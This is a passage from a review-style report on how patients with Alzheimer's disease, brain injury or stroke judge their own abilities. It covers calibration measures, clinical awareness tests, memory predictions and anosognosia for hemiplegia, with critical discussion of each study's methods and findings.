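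The reverse can happen too. Subtracting 0.4 from each of the model's original predictions removes its overconfidence on these tasks and lowers its Brier score to 0.208, but its AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order of the predictions is the same. A user who knows that a model is generally too confident can make this kind of correction. It can't help a model that gives every task the same chance of success, because those predictions don't rank the tasks.

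AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so researchers can also use it when people rate their confidence in words. Terneusen and colleagues describe research in which people with brain injuries chose images to complete patterns and rated their certainty after each choice on a six-point scale. The investigators used AUROC to measure the participants' awareness, so they did not have to decide what percentage each point on the scale stood for.

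### Tests and interviews that clinicians use

Toglia published the Contextual Memory Test in 1993, seven years before the model of awareness she developed with Kirk. The patient first answers questions about his memory and predicts how many of 20 items he will recall. The examiner then shows him a card with 20 line drawings for 90 seconds, all related to either getting ready in the morning or eating in a restaurant. The patient recalls as many as he can and estimates how many he got. After 15 to 20 minutes, he recalls the drawings again without seeing the card and makes a new estimate. In an optional second part, the examiner uses the other card and tells him its theme in advance, to see whether this helps him organise the items. According to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Contextual Memory Test*, a reference page for clinicians, a computerised edition with colour photographs followed in 2019.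 The page also says that the test cannot diagnose a memory disorder by itself and does not suit people with serious language or visual problems.

In *Test-retest reliability and minimal detectable change of the Contextual Memory Test*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave the original version of the test twice, a month apart, to 44 healthy older people and 39 with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking less severe than dementia. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is near 1 when people keep their relative positions from one sitting to the next and near 0 when they do not. The coefficients for prediction error were 0.71 in the healthy group and 0.73 in the impaired group. The coefficients for error in post-task estimates were lower, ranging from 0.07 to 0.59.

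Liao and colleagues suggest that some participants did not know the pictured routines well and that people's sense of control over their memory varies from day to day. A simpler reason, suggested by their figures, is that people differed much less in how wrong their estimates were than in how wrong their predictions were, so small random changes were enough to change how they ranked. Measured in items, the estimates were no less stable than the predictions.

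Even the prediction error can reliably show only large changes in one person. Liao and colleagues calculated that it has to change by about six items out of 20 before an examiner can be confident that the change is more than random variation. Practice also makes changes harder to interpret. At the second sitting, the impaired group remembered about two more items on immediate recall, and their prediction error fell by about one and a half items. The error would fall similarly if they had hardly changed their predictions and simply remembered more, so a clinician could mistake better recall for better awareness.

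The Self-Regulation Skills Interview, by contrast, consists of six questions about a difficulty that the patient names, with no task to perform. Ownsworth, McFarland and Young (2000), in *Development and standardisation of the Self-regulation Skills Interview (SRSI)*, designed it to help clinicians plan and evaluate rehabilitation. *The Functional-Cognitive and Sensory Treatment (F-CaST) to improve rehabilitation outcomes*, a plan for a trial with people with substance use disorders, gives the wording of the questions. The interviewer assesses emergent awareness by asking how the patient knows he has the difficulty, and anticipatory awareness by asking when it is most likely to occur. The other questions are about his motivation to learn strategies, which ones he has thought of, which he uses and how well they work. Scores run from 0 to 10, and lower is better.

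Ownsworth and colleagues found that 61 people with brain injuries had lower awareness and used strategies less well than 43 people without, but were about equally ready to change. Their interview covers everyday situations that a word list cannot reproduce. However, it depends on the patient naming a difficulty, which is a problem if he insists that he has none. It also produces no prediction to compare with a result, so the interviewer has to judge how good the answers are.

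Mahoney, Alvarado and Mendonca (2025), in *Interrater Reliability of the Occupational Therapy Anticipatory Awareness Test*, describe a test that combines questions with two real tasks. In one, the patient chooses four of ten objects from around the home or hospital room and puts them where they belong. In the other, he sorts three medicines for the week. The therapist asks how hard he expects each task to be and what will give him trouble, and during the task asks how he thinks it is going. The patient rates himself from 1 to 5, and the therapist separately rates his awareness from his answers and actions. The test takes 30 to 45 minutes. A therapist can use it to compare the patient's awareness of physical problems with his awareness of problems in thinking, but it gives no overall score, though therapists in the study asked for one.

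In the reliability study, ten occupational therapists scored videos of three patients. Mahoney and colleagues measured agreement between the therapists with a separate intraclass correlation coefficient for each patient, and the results were 0.971, 0.993 and 0.960. These figures apply to the average of all ten therapists' scores. A standard conversion gives about 0.71 to 0.93 for one therapist working alone, as most would in a clinic. Because each coefficient covers a single patient, it reflects agreement about which parts of that patient's performance deserved high or low scores. It does not establish that therapists can reliably tell a more aware patient from a less aware one.

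The therapists agreed most closely on the patients' self-ratings, which they only had to record. Their agreement was strong for anticipatory awareness but only moderate when they had to judge emergent awareness. Mahoney and colleagues call the study a pilot and advise caution because it was small. They also included only patients who could say they had a brain injury and describe some of its effects, so the figures may not apply to patients who deny that anything is wrong.

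## Patients predicting their memory scores

People with Alzheimer's disease tend to predict too high a score before a memory test but judge it accurately soon afterwards, as Brandt and colleagues concluded. *Predictions of verbal episodic memory in persons with Alzheimer's disease* (Schmitter-Edgecombe and Seelye, 2011) compared 20 patients with 20 healthy older people. Participants predicted how many words they would remember from a list, learned and recalled the list, and then predicted again. The patients recalled fewer words than the healthy group, and their first predictions were less accurate. Their second predictions were closer to what they could do.

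The participants also rated how often their memory failed them in everyday life, and people who knew them well did the same for them. Compared with those ratings, the patients overestimated their everyday memory. Schmitter-Edgecombe and Seelye conclude that patients benefit immediately from experience with a task but have difficulty building lasting awareness from it. The word-list results directly support the immediate benefit, but the evidence for the difficulty comes only from the questionnaires.

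In 2000, Moulin, Perfect and Jones compared patients' predictions before and after a memory test and argued that the patients' monitoring of their memory was preserved. Bertrand, Mazancieux and colleagues (2019), in *In the here and now*, count this work among several studies in which patients overestimated their memory before a test but judged it accurately afterwards. The revision matters because patients who could not monitor their memory would not notice how few words they had recalled and would have no reason to lower their predictions. However, the second judgement is much easier, because a patient can count the words she has just said.

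### An old belief or a failure to monitor

An overestimate before the test is weak evidence of poor monitoring, because the patient hasn't heard the list and has nothing to monitor yet. She has to answer from her general opinion of her memory. If she formed that opinion over the decades when her memory was good, and the disease has kept her from revising it, she will predict a score she could once have reached. She gets fresh evidence during the test and uses it afterwards. On this reading, her monitoring works but her belief about her memory is out of date. Bertrand and colleagues attribute this outdated belief to the memory disorder itself, because patients notice their failures but don't update their long-term view of themselves.

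Healthy people seem to answer in much the same way. In *Relationships between episodic memory performance prediction and sociodemographic variables*, the predictions of older people in São Paulo were almost unrelated to their scores, which suggests that they also relied on a rough idea of how much people remember. This misleads them less because their memory has changed less. The patients may therefore overestimate their scores because they are making an ordinary guess based on an outdated estimate.

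A patient might also have no particular belief about her own memory and guess a score that sounds reasonable for anybody. That prediction would be too high as well, since most people remember more than she does. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need predictions the same people made before they became ill.

Both explanations imply that patients should predict their scores more accurately if they have some evidence about the task first. Bertrand and colleagues ran a test that gave such evidence to 18 people with Alzheimer's disease and 23 healthy older people.

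### Digits that patients can hold in mind

They used digit span, the longest series of digits a person can repeat straight after hearing it. In the forward version the person repeats the digits in the same order, and in the backward version in reverse. Participants first said how many digits, from 0 to 9, they could remember. The examiner then presented series of increasing length, and after each one the participant said whether they could repeat it, without doing so. If they said yes to three digits and no to four, their predicted span was three. They then took the ordinary test, made the yes-or-no judgements again with new digits, and answered the opening question again.

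| Average number of digits | Forward, healthy | Forward, patients | Backward, healthy | Backward, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 5.17 | 4.78 | 4.35 | 3.89 |
| Yes-or-no judgements before the test | 5.96 | 4.67 | 4.48 | 3.83 |
| Actual span | 6.00 | 4.67 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Yes-or-no judgements after the test | 6.26 | 4.89 | 4.96 | 4.00 |
| Final prediction | 5.61 | 4.61 | 4.39 | 3.83 |

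The patients had shorter digit spans than the healthy group, but their yes-or-no judgements before the test matched their spans almost exactly on average. Bertrand and colleagues think participants silently tested themselves. A series of digits lasts only a few seconds, so a patient can run through it, notice that she has forgotten the last digits and say no. She can't test herself this way on a list of words she hasn't heard yet.

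Even the patients' first predictions, which they made before hearing any digits, were only 0.11 too high on average in both versions. This average understates how far off individual patients were, because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Before the forward test, 33 percent of patients overestimated their span, compared with 17 percent of the healthy group. Before the backward test, the figures were 56 and 26 percent. Bertrand and colleagues also compared the size of the errors, regardless of direction, and found no significant difference between the groups in either version.

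A study of 18 patients can easily miss a moderate difference. When Bertrand and colleagues repeated the forward analysis without one patient whose results were extreme, the patients' judgements before the test tended to be less accurate than those of the healthy group, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Their judgements after the test showed no such tendency. This is consistent with the pattern from word lists, but weaker.

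On the outdated-belief reading, patients should have overestimated their digit span by more than Bertrand and colleagues found. The overestimate may have been small because healthy people underestimate their digit span. Their first forward predictions averaged 5.17, while their actual span was 6.00. Patients who still held a healthy person's opinion of their span would have predicted about 5.2 and overestimated their actual span of 4.67 by only half a digit, because the old underestimate would have offset part of the decline.

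The correlations support the idea that people guess when they have no evidence, whether or not they are ill. In the forward version, the correlation between the first prediction and the actual span was −0.03 for patients and 0.04 for the healthy group. For the yes-or-no judgements before the test, it was 0.60 and 0.56, and for the final predictions 0.77 and 0.55. So hardly anyone in either group knew how their span compared with other people's until they had some digits to try. The pattern was less clear in the backward version, where the patients' final predictions had a correlation of only 0.17 with their spans, against 0.65 in the healthy group. With so few people, though, even this gap was not statistically reliable.

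### Judging one item at a time

A patient who overestimates her total may still know which items she is likely to forget. Thomas, Lee and Balota, in *Metacognitive Monitoring and Dementia*, tested this in people with very mild Alzheimer's disease. In their first experiment, 24 patients and 31 healthy older people studied 45 word pairs for four seconds each. After each pair, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recall the second word when shown the first. Some pairs were unrelated, such as "door" and "nurse", and others were closely related, such as "boy" and "girl".

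The patients' ratings averaged 4.6 for unrelated pairs and 6.7 for closely related ones, almost the same as the healthy group's 4.8 and 6.7. But the patients recalled only 25 percent of the unrelated pairs and 37 percent of the related ones, while the healthy group recalled 32 and 60 percent. People who had not revised their opinion of their memory would produce this pattern. Thomas and colleagues did not calculate overconfidence, because a rating of 6 out of 10 need not mean a 60 percent chance of recall.

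They measured discrimination with gamma, a correlation that is positive if people give higher ratings to the items they later recall, zero if the ratings are no better than guesses, and negative if the higher ratings go to items they forget. Within each type of pair, the patients' average gamma was between 0.27 and 0.50, similar to the healthy group's. An earlier, small study by Moulin, Perfect and Jones had less encouraging results. According to Thomas and colleagues, patients in that study gave lower ratings to words that most people find hard, but their ratings were no better than chance as predictions of which words they themselves would recall.

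A second experiment showed what patients rely on when they make these ratings. Some word associations work mainly in one direction. For example, "kittens" brings "cats" to mind much more readily than the reverse. Thomas and colleagues included pairs such as "welcome" and "thanks", in which the second word was a good reminder of the first but not the other way round. The connection is obvious while both words are on the screen, but it helps much less in the test, when the participant sees only "welcome".

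All the groups rated these misleading pairs about as highly as pairs that worked in the useful direction, but recalled fewer of them. Young adults could still tell to some extent which of these pairs they would recall, with an average gamma of 0.35. Healthy older people were close to guessing, at 0.06. The patients' gamma was −0.39, so they tended to give higher ratings to the pairs they went on to forget. They seem to have judged the pairs by how well the two words went together and been unable to set this aside. Since healthy older people also had trouble, the patients' error looks like a more severe form of a common one.

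In a third experiment, patients studied each word with its category, a rhyme or its first two letters. They gave their highest ratings to words studied with a category, such as "carrot" with "vegetable", and their lowest to words studied with letters. Their recall followed the same order, at 40 percent for categories, 20 percent for rhymes and 12 percent for letters. These patients still knew what makes things easy to remember, which in Toglia and Kirk's terms is knowledge of how thinking works, even if they misunderstood their own abilities. Patients with more advanced disease might do worse.

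### Predicting recognition after recall has failed

Meunier-Duperray, Souchay and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the domain specificity and the neural correlates of memory unawareness*, collected feeling-of-knowing judgements from 50 patients and 29 healthy older people. Participants studied 20 word pairs, such as "nuclear" and "electron". They then saw the first word of each pair and tried to recall the second. Whether or not they recalled it, they predicted, yes or no, that they would recognise it later. Finally, they tried to pick it out from five related words. In a separate task they did the same with dictionary definitions, which tested general knowledge instead of newly learned material.

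For the word pairs, the patients' "yes" predictions came true 34.8 percent of the time, compared with 67.1 percent in the healthy group. For definitions, the figures were 45.6 and 65.0 percent. By this measure, the patients were worse at predicting their recognition, especially of recent material. But they recognised fewer words, so their "yes" predictions would come true less often even if they were as good as healthy people at telling the words they would recognise from those they wouldn't.

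Meunier-Duperray and colleagues therefore also calculated AUROC for the words that participants had failed to recall. For word pairs it was 0.53 in patients and 0.56 in healthy people, and for definitions 0.53 and 0.51. Neither difference was significant. The researchers conclude that the patients' main problem is a bias toward one answer, and that patients can still adjust their judgements to their memory.

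These results only weakly support preserved discrimination. The healthy participants had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing, so there was little room for patients to score lower. Some patients also gave the same answer for every word, which produces an AUROC of 0.5 whatever they know. The study makes it hard to argue that patients are much worse than healthy people at this kind of judgement, but the judgement may be too difficult for both groups.

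Patients may also have less evidence on which to base their predictions. After choosing each word, participants said whether they remembered something specific about learning it, such as a thought they had at the time, or only knew that it was right. Patients remembered something specific for 6 percent of their correct choices, and healthy people for 47 percent. Meunier-Duperray and colleagues suggest that patients judge by how familiar the first word of a pair feels, because they recover so little about the second. A patient may monitor their memory as carefully as anyone else and still predict wrongly, because "nuclear" can feel familiar even when they have forgotten "electron".

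This limits the claim that monitoring is preserved. Patients monitor themselves well when the evidence is in front of them, as with a series of digits or the few words they have just recalled. They do worse when they have to search their memory for the evidence, because the disease has damaged that memory.

### Predictions that are too low, and the brain

Genon, Simon and colleagues, in *Relating pessimistic memory predictions to Alzheimer’s disease brain structure*, found the opposite error. They showed 22 patients and 17 healthy older people strangers' faces and names. Participants read each name aloud, said whether it suited the face and then tried to recall it, repeating the procedure until they succeeded. Ten minutes later, they saw each face again and rated their chance of recognising the name on a four-point scale, from "not at all" to already knowing it. They then tried to pick the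 right name from four.

When the patients chose correctly, they had more often rated their chance as low than as high, and they had given these low ratings more often than the healthy group. The two groups made similar predictions for the names of famous people. An outdated belief that their memory is good can't explain why patients were too pessimistic about the names they had just learned.

Genon and colleagues favour the explanation that the patients monitored their memory poorly. They also suggest that the learning procedure may have made patients briefly aware of their memory problems by repeatedly confronting them with names they had failed to recall. The pessimism would then fit the outdated-belief reading after all. The patients would have based their predictions on recent failures, but then recognised more names than those failures suggested.

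The scoring method may also explain some of the pessimism. Genon and colleagues analysed only the predictions that came before correct choices, so a high prediction followed by a wrong choice did not count. Someone who picks at random from four names will be right a quarter of the time. If a patient says that she probably won't recognise a name and then guesses it correctly, her low prediction was still a fair judgement of her memory. The patients remembered the new names less well than the healthy group did, so lucky guesses probably made up more of their correct choices.

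Nineteen of the patients had brain scans. Those who were more pessimistic before correct choices had less grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cells, in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. This region is low on the outer side of the frontal lobe, and earlier imaging studies link it to checking retrieved memories. A broader analysis also linked pessimism to less tissue in the right medial temporal lobe and in the posterior cingulate cortex, near the middle of the brain. Genon and colleagues found no such relation in 36 healthy older people who did a similar task.

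Meunier-Duperray and colleagues also scanned some of their participants. Patients whose "yes" predictions about word pairs were less often correct used less glucose in parts of the right frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, a sign of lower activity there. The researchers found these relations only when they looked at regions they had chosen in advance. A search of the whole brain found nothing significant.

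Both studies implicate the right frontal lobe, but they measured different errors, and the exact locations are uncertain because there were so few patients. No patient in either study was asked to predict a total score before seeing the material. The scans are therefore better evidence about how patients judge particular memories than about where an outdated belief might come from.

### Brain injury and judgements after a task

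People with traumatic brain injuries can also have a general opinion of their memory that doesn't match their scores. Before the smartphone tasks described earlier, Bourke and colleagues asked the patients and controls to rate their overall memory and attention. Controls who rated their memory higher also did better on a working memory test, which required remembering pictures and their positions on a grid. The patients' ratings had no reliable relation to their scores, and this difference between the groups was significant.

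For attention, higher ratings went with better scores across all participants, and the strength of this relation did not differ significantly between patients and controls. Bourke and colleagues nevertheless describe the relation as present only in the controls, but a relation that is significant in one group and not in the other is not enough to conclude that the groups differ.

These general ratings are closer to intellectual awareness than to a prediction. They show that a brain-injured patient's opinion of his memory is a poor guide to his performance, but not how well he would predict his score on a word list.

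The ratings participants gave after each task are easier to compare with the Alzheimer's studies. On the working memory test and two tests of recognising emotions in faces, the gap between rating and score did not differ significantly between patients and controls. But on three tests of speed, such as tapping the screen when a target appeared, the patients overestimated themselves more than the controls did. The controls were on average about 14 years younger, but the results were similar when Bourke and colleagues adjusted for age and education. For the other two tasks, they report in the results section that the patients underestimated themselves more than the controls did, but write in the discussion that the patients overestimated themselves.

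In both groups, people with lower mood or more anxiety rated themselves lower relative to their scores. A patient can therefore appear more aware of his limits partly because he is depressed.

The difference between memory and speed may come from what people can observe during the task. The working memory test became harder after each success and ended after three failures in a row. Everyone therefore rated themselves just after making several mistakes, which Bourke and colleagues warn could have influenced the ratings. In a reaction-time test, a slow person still hits every target and cannot tell that other people are faster. A patient who was quick before his injury may then fall back on his old opinion of himself, even after doing the task.

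By this account, doing a task corrects a patient's judgement only if the patient can notice failing at it. The Alzheimer's studies here used memory tests, in which patients can notice that they can't recall the words or digits, so the results don't show that people correct themselves after a task if they have Alzheimer's disease but not if they have a brain injury. To compare the two conditions fairly, researchers would have to give both groups the same tests of memory and speed.

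## Patients predicting what a paralysed limb can do

People who predict their score on a word list haven't heard the words yet, so a wrong prediction may only reflect an old opinion of their memory. A patient with hemiplegia has much more evidence, because he has been unable to move his arm since the stroke and can look at it while he answers. If he still says he can clap his hands, he has either not taken in this evidence or not used it.

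Examiners test patients' predictions by asking how well they could do everyday actions with one hand or two, then having them try some. Questions about two-handed actions are useful partly because they don't mention the paralysed arm. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, warn that patients who go through the same interview repeatedly may learn the expected answers. A patient who has learned to say that his left arm is paralysed may still claim that he can shuffle cards.

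### Rating one-handed and two-handed actions

In the main study, *Anosognosia for plegia* ("plegia" means paralysis), Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004) tested 64 stroke patients from seven hospitals, 42 with damage to the right half of the brain and 22 with damage to the left. On average, the right-brain patients were tested about eight weeks after their strokes and the left-brain patients about eleven.

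The examiner asked patients how well they could do an action now, compared with their normal ability. Ten meant as well as usual and zero meant not at all, so someone who had always been bad at shuffling cards could still answer ten. Some actions, such as tying a knot and clapping, needed both hands, while others needed only one hand or both legs. Beccherle and colleagues counted patients as overrating themselves if their rating was at least five points higher than the examiner's. These patients explained how they would manage the action, then attempted three two-handed actions and rated themselves again.

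Aimola Davies, White and Davies, in *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*, list the study's rates of unawareness. Twelve of the 42 right-brain patients (29 percent) were unaware of the problem with their arm, but none of the 22 left-brain patients were. Unawareness of difficulties with daily activities was more common, at 52 percent of the right-brain patients and 14 percent of the left-brain patients. These higher figures probably come from an interview question about eating, dressing, washing and getting about, so they don't measure how many patients overrated themselves on two-handed actions. Some patients who reported no difficulty may have been right, because people find ways to dress with one hand.

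Nimmo-Smith, Marcel and Tegner (2005) analysed the patients' self-ratings further in *A diagnostic test of unawareness of bilateral motor task abilities in anosognosia*. They report that more patients are unaware that they can't do tasks needing both arms or both legs than are unaware of the paralysis itself, and that this unawareness lasts longer. They also looked for the questions that best identified patients who consistently overrated themselves. Three questions about two-handed actions and two about two-legged ones each identified more than 80 percent of those patients and correctly excluded more than 80 percent of the others.

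Whether a patient can tie a knot was one of the better questions, but the answer can still mislead. Aimola Davies and colleagues asked a man whose right side was completely paralysed whether he could tie a handkerchief to a ring. He said yes, then did it with his left hand. If they had recorded only his answer, they would have counted an accurate prediction as a sign of anosognosia. They therefore recommend that patients demonstrate any two-handed action they say they can do, or at least describe how they would do it.

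The scale also makes overestimates more likely. If an arm is completely paralysed and an action needs both hands, the correct rating is zero, so a patient can only err by rating himself too high. A patient who guesses or misunderstands the scale can therefore look unaware. In another test, the VATA-M, patients look at drawings of twelve actions that need both hands or both legs and rate how well they could do each on a four-point scale. The examiner compares their ratings with a carer's. To guard against guessing and misunderstanding, the test includes check questions about one-handed and impossible actions.

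The VATA-M requires little language, so patients whose strokes have damaged their speech can take it. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) describes a study that used it with patients who had left-hemisphere damage. The VATA-M identified 12 of 30 patients as unaware, while a spoken interview identified 2 of the 20 who could take it. The ten patients who couldn't take the interview could in principle account for the whole difference. The study is still good evidence that interviews miss some unaware patients with left-hemisphere damage, either because the patients can't take the interview or because it doesn't detect their unawareness.

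Marcel and colleagues also had patients predict how many words they could produce in a minute and how many digits they could repeat. The patients did not generally overestimate abilities other than movement. On these tests, patients with left-brain damage overestimated themselves more than those with right-brain damage, although anosognosia for paralysis occurred mostly after right-brain damage. General optimism therefore can't explain why a paralysed patient expects to be able to clap.

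### Admitting the paralysis but not its consequences

Aimola Davies and colleagues retell a case that House and Hodges published in 1988. An 89-year-old woman had been paralysed on her left side for six months. She acknowledged that her left arm was weak, and when the examiners showed her how little she could move, she rated the strength of her left hand at zero out of ten and her left leg at two. She was using a wheelchair, yet she insisted that she could walk upstairs unaided if she were allowed to. Marcel and colleagues found several patients who similarly acknowledged that their left arm was paralysed but overrated their ability to tie a knot, clap or shuffle cards.

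These patients have intellectual awareness without anticipatory awareness, a combination the pyramid allows. Moro and colleagues (2021) call this anticipatory unawareness and credit the observation to Marcel's group. However, Crosson and colleagues counted some understanding of what a deficit means for daily life as part of intellectual awareness. By that standard, the woman who thought she could climb the stairs had only partial intellectual awareness, and her wrong prediction could come from that gap in her general knowledge.

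Beccherle and colleagues apply the three levels to hemiplegia somewhat differently. In their account, patients with anticipatory awareness know that an action is impossible without trying it, and patients with emergent awareness find out when they try. Patients with intellectual awareness know that they have had a stroke and what it can cause, but still claim that they can move, even after they fail. A patient can therefore meet this definition without admitting to being paralysed. As a result, two clinicians could both record intellectual awareness, one for a patient who said "my arm is paralysed" and the other for a patient who said only "I had a stroke".

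A patient's level of awareness affects his safety. Discovering a paralysis only by attempting a movement is harmless when the movement is clapping, but a patient who tries to stand on a paralysed leg may fall. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (2025) cites such risks as a reason to give different treatment to patients who recognise a deficit only when they attempt an action.

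### Rating the examiner in the same condition

Marcel and colleagues also asked patients to rate how well the examiner could do each task, such as tying a knot, if the examiner were in the patient's present state. Some patients who overrated themselves did not overrate the examiner. Both questions referred to the patient's present state, so the question about the examiner gave no extra hint that anything was wrong with the patient.

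These patients seem to have had the information they needed to predict accurately, but not to have used it when asked about themselves. Marcel and colleagues describe this as split awareness of a single aspect of the paralysis. The amnesic man from the start of this report also judged someone else more accurately than himself, but he was rating his healthy wife's memory. Marcel's patients had to judge what the examiner could do with their condition, which they could hardly do without some knowledge of it.

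Patients may answer differently about themselves and the examiner because of memory. A patient has tied his own shoelaces thousands of times, and the question may bring those occasions to mind. He has no memories of a half-paralysed examiner, so he has to work out the answer from the condition. The ratings also fit another explanation, that patients find it painful to admit their own disability but not an imaginary one.

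The finding also may not apply to most patients. Aimola Davies and colleagues note that Berti and colleagues used a similar procedure in 1996 and found no difference between the two forms of the question. A patient who has no information about his paralysis should overrate the examiner as well as himself, and Berti's group may have tested more patients like that. Asking the second question takes a clinician only a minute and may reveal knowledge that a patient's rating of himself does not show.

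### Predictions that show in what patients do

The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran had patients choose between a one-handed and a two-handed task. The choice serves as a prediction, because a person who expects to fail at tying a bow has good reason to choose the one-handed task. Simioni and colleagues describe a study that used this method with 17 patients with left-brain damage. Four of them chose in a way that suggested unawareness, although all 17 had admitted their paralysis when interviewed. This is again consistent with intellectual awareness without anticipatory awareness. But a patient can also choose a harder task because it is more interesting, so a choice is less direct evidence of what the patient expects than a rating is.

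Cocchini and colleagues (2018), in *Unawareness and distorted perception of task difficulty*, developed the idea into the Errand Choice Test. Patients see pairs of drawings, one of a one-handed task such as combing their hair and one of a two-handed task such as folding a sheet of paper in half, and say which would be easier for them in their current condition. They also judge how difficult the tasks are regardless of their condition. According to Beccherle and colleagues, the patients made this second judgement much as healthy people did. But when they had to consider their own condition, 31 percent of the 73 patients gave distorted answers, with no difference between those with left-brain and right-brain damage.

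The test therefore separates not knowing what a task involves from not knowing how one's own condition affects it, which an ordinary rating doesn't separate. The patients with distorted answers knew what folding paper involves but failed to take into account how their own condition changed its difficulty. Some patients did well on this test but badly on the VATA-M, or the reverse, so neither test alone identifies everyone who predicts wrongly.

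In 2010 Cocchini, Beschin, Fotopoulou and Della Sala gave 30 patients with right-brain damage tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one. They scored how the patients approached the tasks instead of what they said. For example, a patient who expects to carry a tray with one hand will put that hand under the middle, while a patient who expects to use both will take hold of one end, and the tray will tip because the paralysed hand can't support the other end.

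Some patients who denied their paralysis approached the tasks in a way that allowed for it, while some who admitted it acted as if both hands worked. *Understanding motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes the same mismatch between words and actions in everyday behaviour, where some patients admit that they are paralysed but try to walk, and others deny it but stay in bed.

Implicit knowledge shows in a person's actions but not in their statements. A patient who rates his ability highly may therefore still have some information about his paralysis. His rating may help predict what he will tell his family or agree to in therapy, but an examiner has to watch him to find out whether he will try to get out of bed. It is more dangerous when a patient gives an accurate rating but still stands up on a paralysed leg.

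Behaviour can also suggest more knowledge than a patient has. After several weeks with one working arm, he may put his hand under the middle of a tray out of habit, without expecting the other hand to fail, or stay in bed because a nurse told him to. The verbal evidence for partial knowledge is also ambiguous. When Marcel and colleagues asked patients how they would do the actions they had overrated their ability to do, some gave bizarre explanations that suggested some awareness of the paralysis. A patient who says he would need a robot to help him seems to know that something is wrong, but it isn't clear what he thinks it is.

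### Why patients expect the limb to work

When a person decides to raise an arm, the brain sends a command and predicts the movement. A process called a comparator checks that prediction against what the arm does. If the arm stays down, the mismatch alerts the person to the failure. Piedimonte and colleagues (2015) propose that some patients with anosognosia still form normal intentions to move but have a damaged comparator. Such a patient intends to lift his arm, detects no mismatch and believes the arm has moved.

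Drawing experiments support the first half of this proposal. When healthy people draw lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines bend toward ovals. Garbarini and Pia (2013), in *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors*, explain that such effects seem to depend more on how the brain represents an action than on carrying it out. Beccherle and colleagues report that when patients with anosognosia tried to draw circles with the paralysed hand, which did not move, the lines they drew with the healthy hand also became ovals. The patients were evidently planning or imagining the circles, but the ovals don't show that they mistook the plan for a movement.

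This theory is better at explaining why a patient claims to have clapped than why he expects to be able to. To explain the expectation, it has to assume that a patient who believes he succeeds whenever he tries will expect to succeed again. The theory doesn't fit the woman who rated her hand at zero but still expected to climb the stairs.

Another possibility is that evidence of the paralysis never reaches the patient. He may have lost feeling in the limb or have spatial neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space or of the body. However, Aimola Davies and colleagues point out that someone who can't feel an arm could still learn from other evidence that it is paralysed. Marcel and colleagues also found patients who noticed their failures but quickly forgot them, so missing feedback can't explain those patients' predictions. The researchers had also tested sensation, neglect and mental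 flexibility, and no single factor or combination accounted for every patient.

The remaining explanation is that patients fail to revise an old belief. Davies, Aimola Davies and Coltheart (2005), in *Anosognosia and the two-factor theory of delusions*, argue that this takes two impairments. One deprives the patient of the normal experience of failing to move, and the other, a cognitive impairment, keeps him from correcting his belief by other means, such as a doctor's explanation. *Anosognosia for Motor Impairments as a Delusion* describes the result as a continued belief, because the patient goes on believing what was true before the stroke. The outdated-belief account of Alzheimer's disease is similar, except that there the patients' poor memory is what prevents the revision. (Experiments on belief updating and error-based training test this explanation more directly.)

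A single high rating fits all three explanations, but comparing a patient's ratings can narrow them down. If he overrates himself but not the examiner, neither missing feedback nor an illusion of movement is enough to explain the error, because he evidently has some information about the paralysis. If he admits the paralysis but claims he can clap, he has probably corrected one belief without correcting others that depend on it. If he overrates both himself and the examiner, he may lack this information, or he may have misunderstood the question about the examiner.

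The ratings are less useful for distinguishing denial from a failure to revise beliefs. According to Discover's *The Brain That Misplaced Its Body*, Ramachandran objected to denial as a general explanation by asking why only people with right-brain strokes should need to protect themselves from the truth. That objection is weaker now, because in the 16 group studies that Simioni and colleagues reviewed, between 3.6 and 50 percent of patients with left-brain damage were unaware of their motor deficits. Interviews probably missed others whose language was impaired. Most studies still find anosognosia more often after right-brain damage, and denial alone doesn't explain that difference.

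Marcel and colleagues concluded that anosognosia for hemiplegia has several causes. If so, averaging predictions across a group of patients could hide the differences that would identify those causes. Even an individual patient's predictions can't show whether he will feel his paralysed hand move when he tries to clap. An examiner has to ask him during the attempt.

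## Noticing errors during a task, and whether the levels depend on one another

An examiner who interrupts a patient to ask how a task is going may change the answer, because the patient can take the question as a sign that something is wrong. Researchers who study emergent awareness therefore mostly use two other methods. In one, the patient does an everyday task such as making toast while an observer counts the errors and notes which ones the patient corrects or reacts to. In the other, the patient does a long, repetitive attention task and signals each error by pressing a key or speaking. Both methods measure the share of errors that the patient noticed, so someone who makes many errors can still get a perfect score by noticing all of them.

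### Errors in everyday actions

Hart, Giovannetti and colleagues (1998), in *Awareness of errors in naturalistic action after traumatic brain injury*, watched 18 people who had suffered severe brain injuries one to six months earlier and 18 controls do everyday tasks such as wrapping a gift. They made the tasks harder by adding distracting objects or setting several tasks at once. For each error, they recorded whether the person corrected it or showed awareness of it in some other way.

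The patients corrected and showed awareness of a smaller share of their errors than the controls. Hart and colleagues had chosen patients whose error rate was comparable to the controls'. This matters because people who make many errors have more to keep track of and may miss some for that reason alone. On the hardest level, the patients made more errors than the controls but did not rate themselves as having coped any worse with its mental demands.

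Hart and colleagues suggest that patients lack the attention to carry out a routine action and check it at the same time. If so, a patient might notice an error while making toast but miss the same error when he is also packing a lunchbox, even though his beliefs about himself haven't changed.

An observer can only count the errors that a patient shows he has noticed. A patient who realises he has used the wrong wrapping paper but carries on in silence looks the same as one who hasn't realised. Asking patients to signal their errors avoids this problem, but they then have to remember to signal, so a forgetful patient may look less aware than he is.

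### Signalling errors, and the brain's response to them

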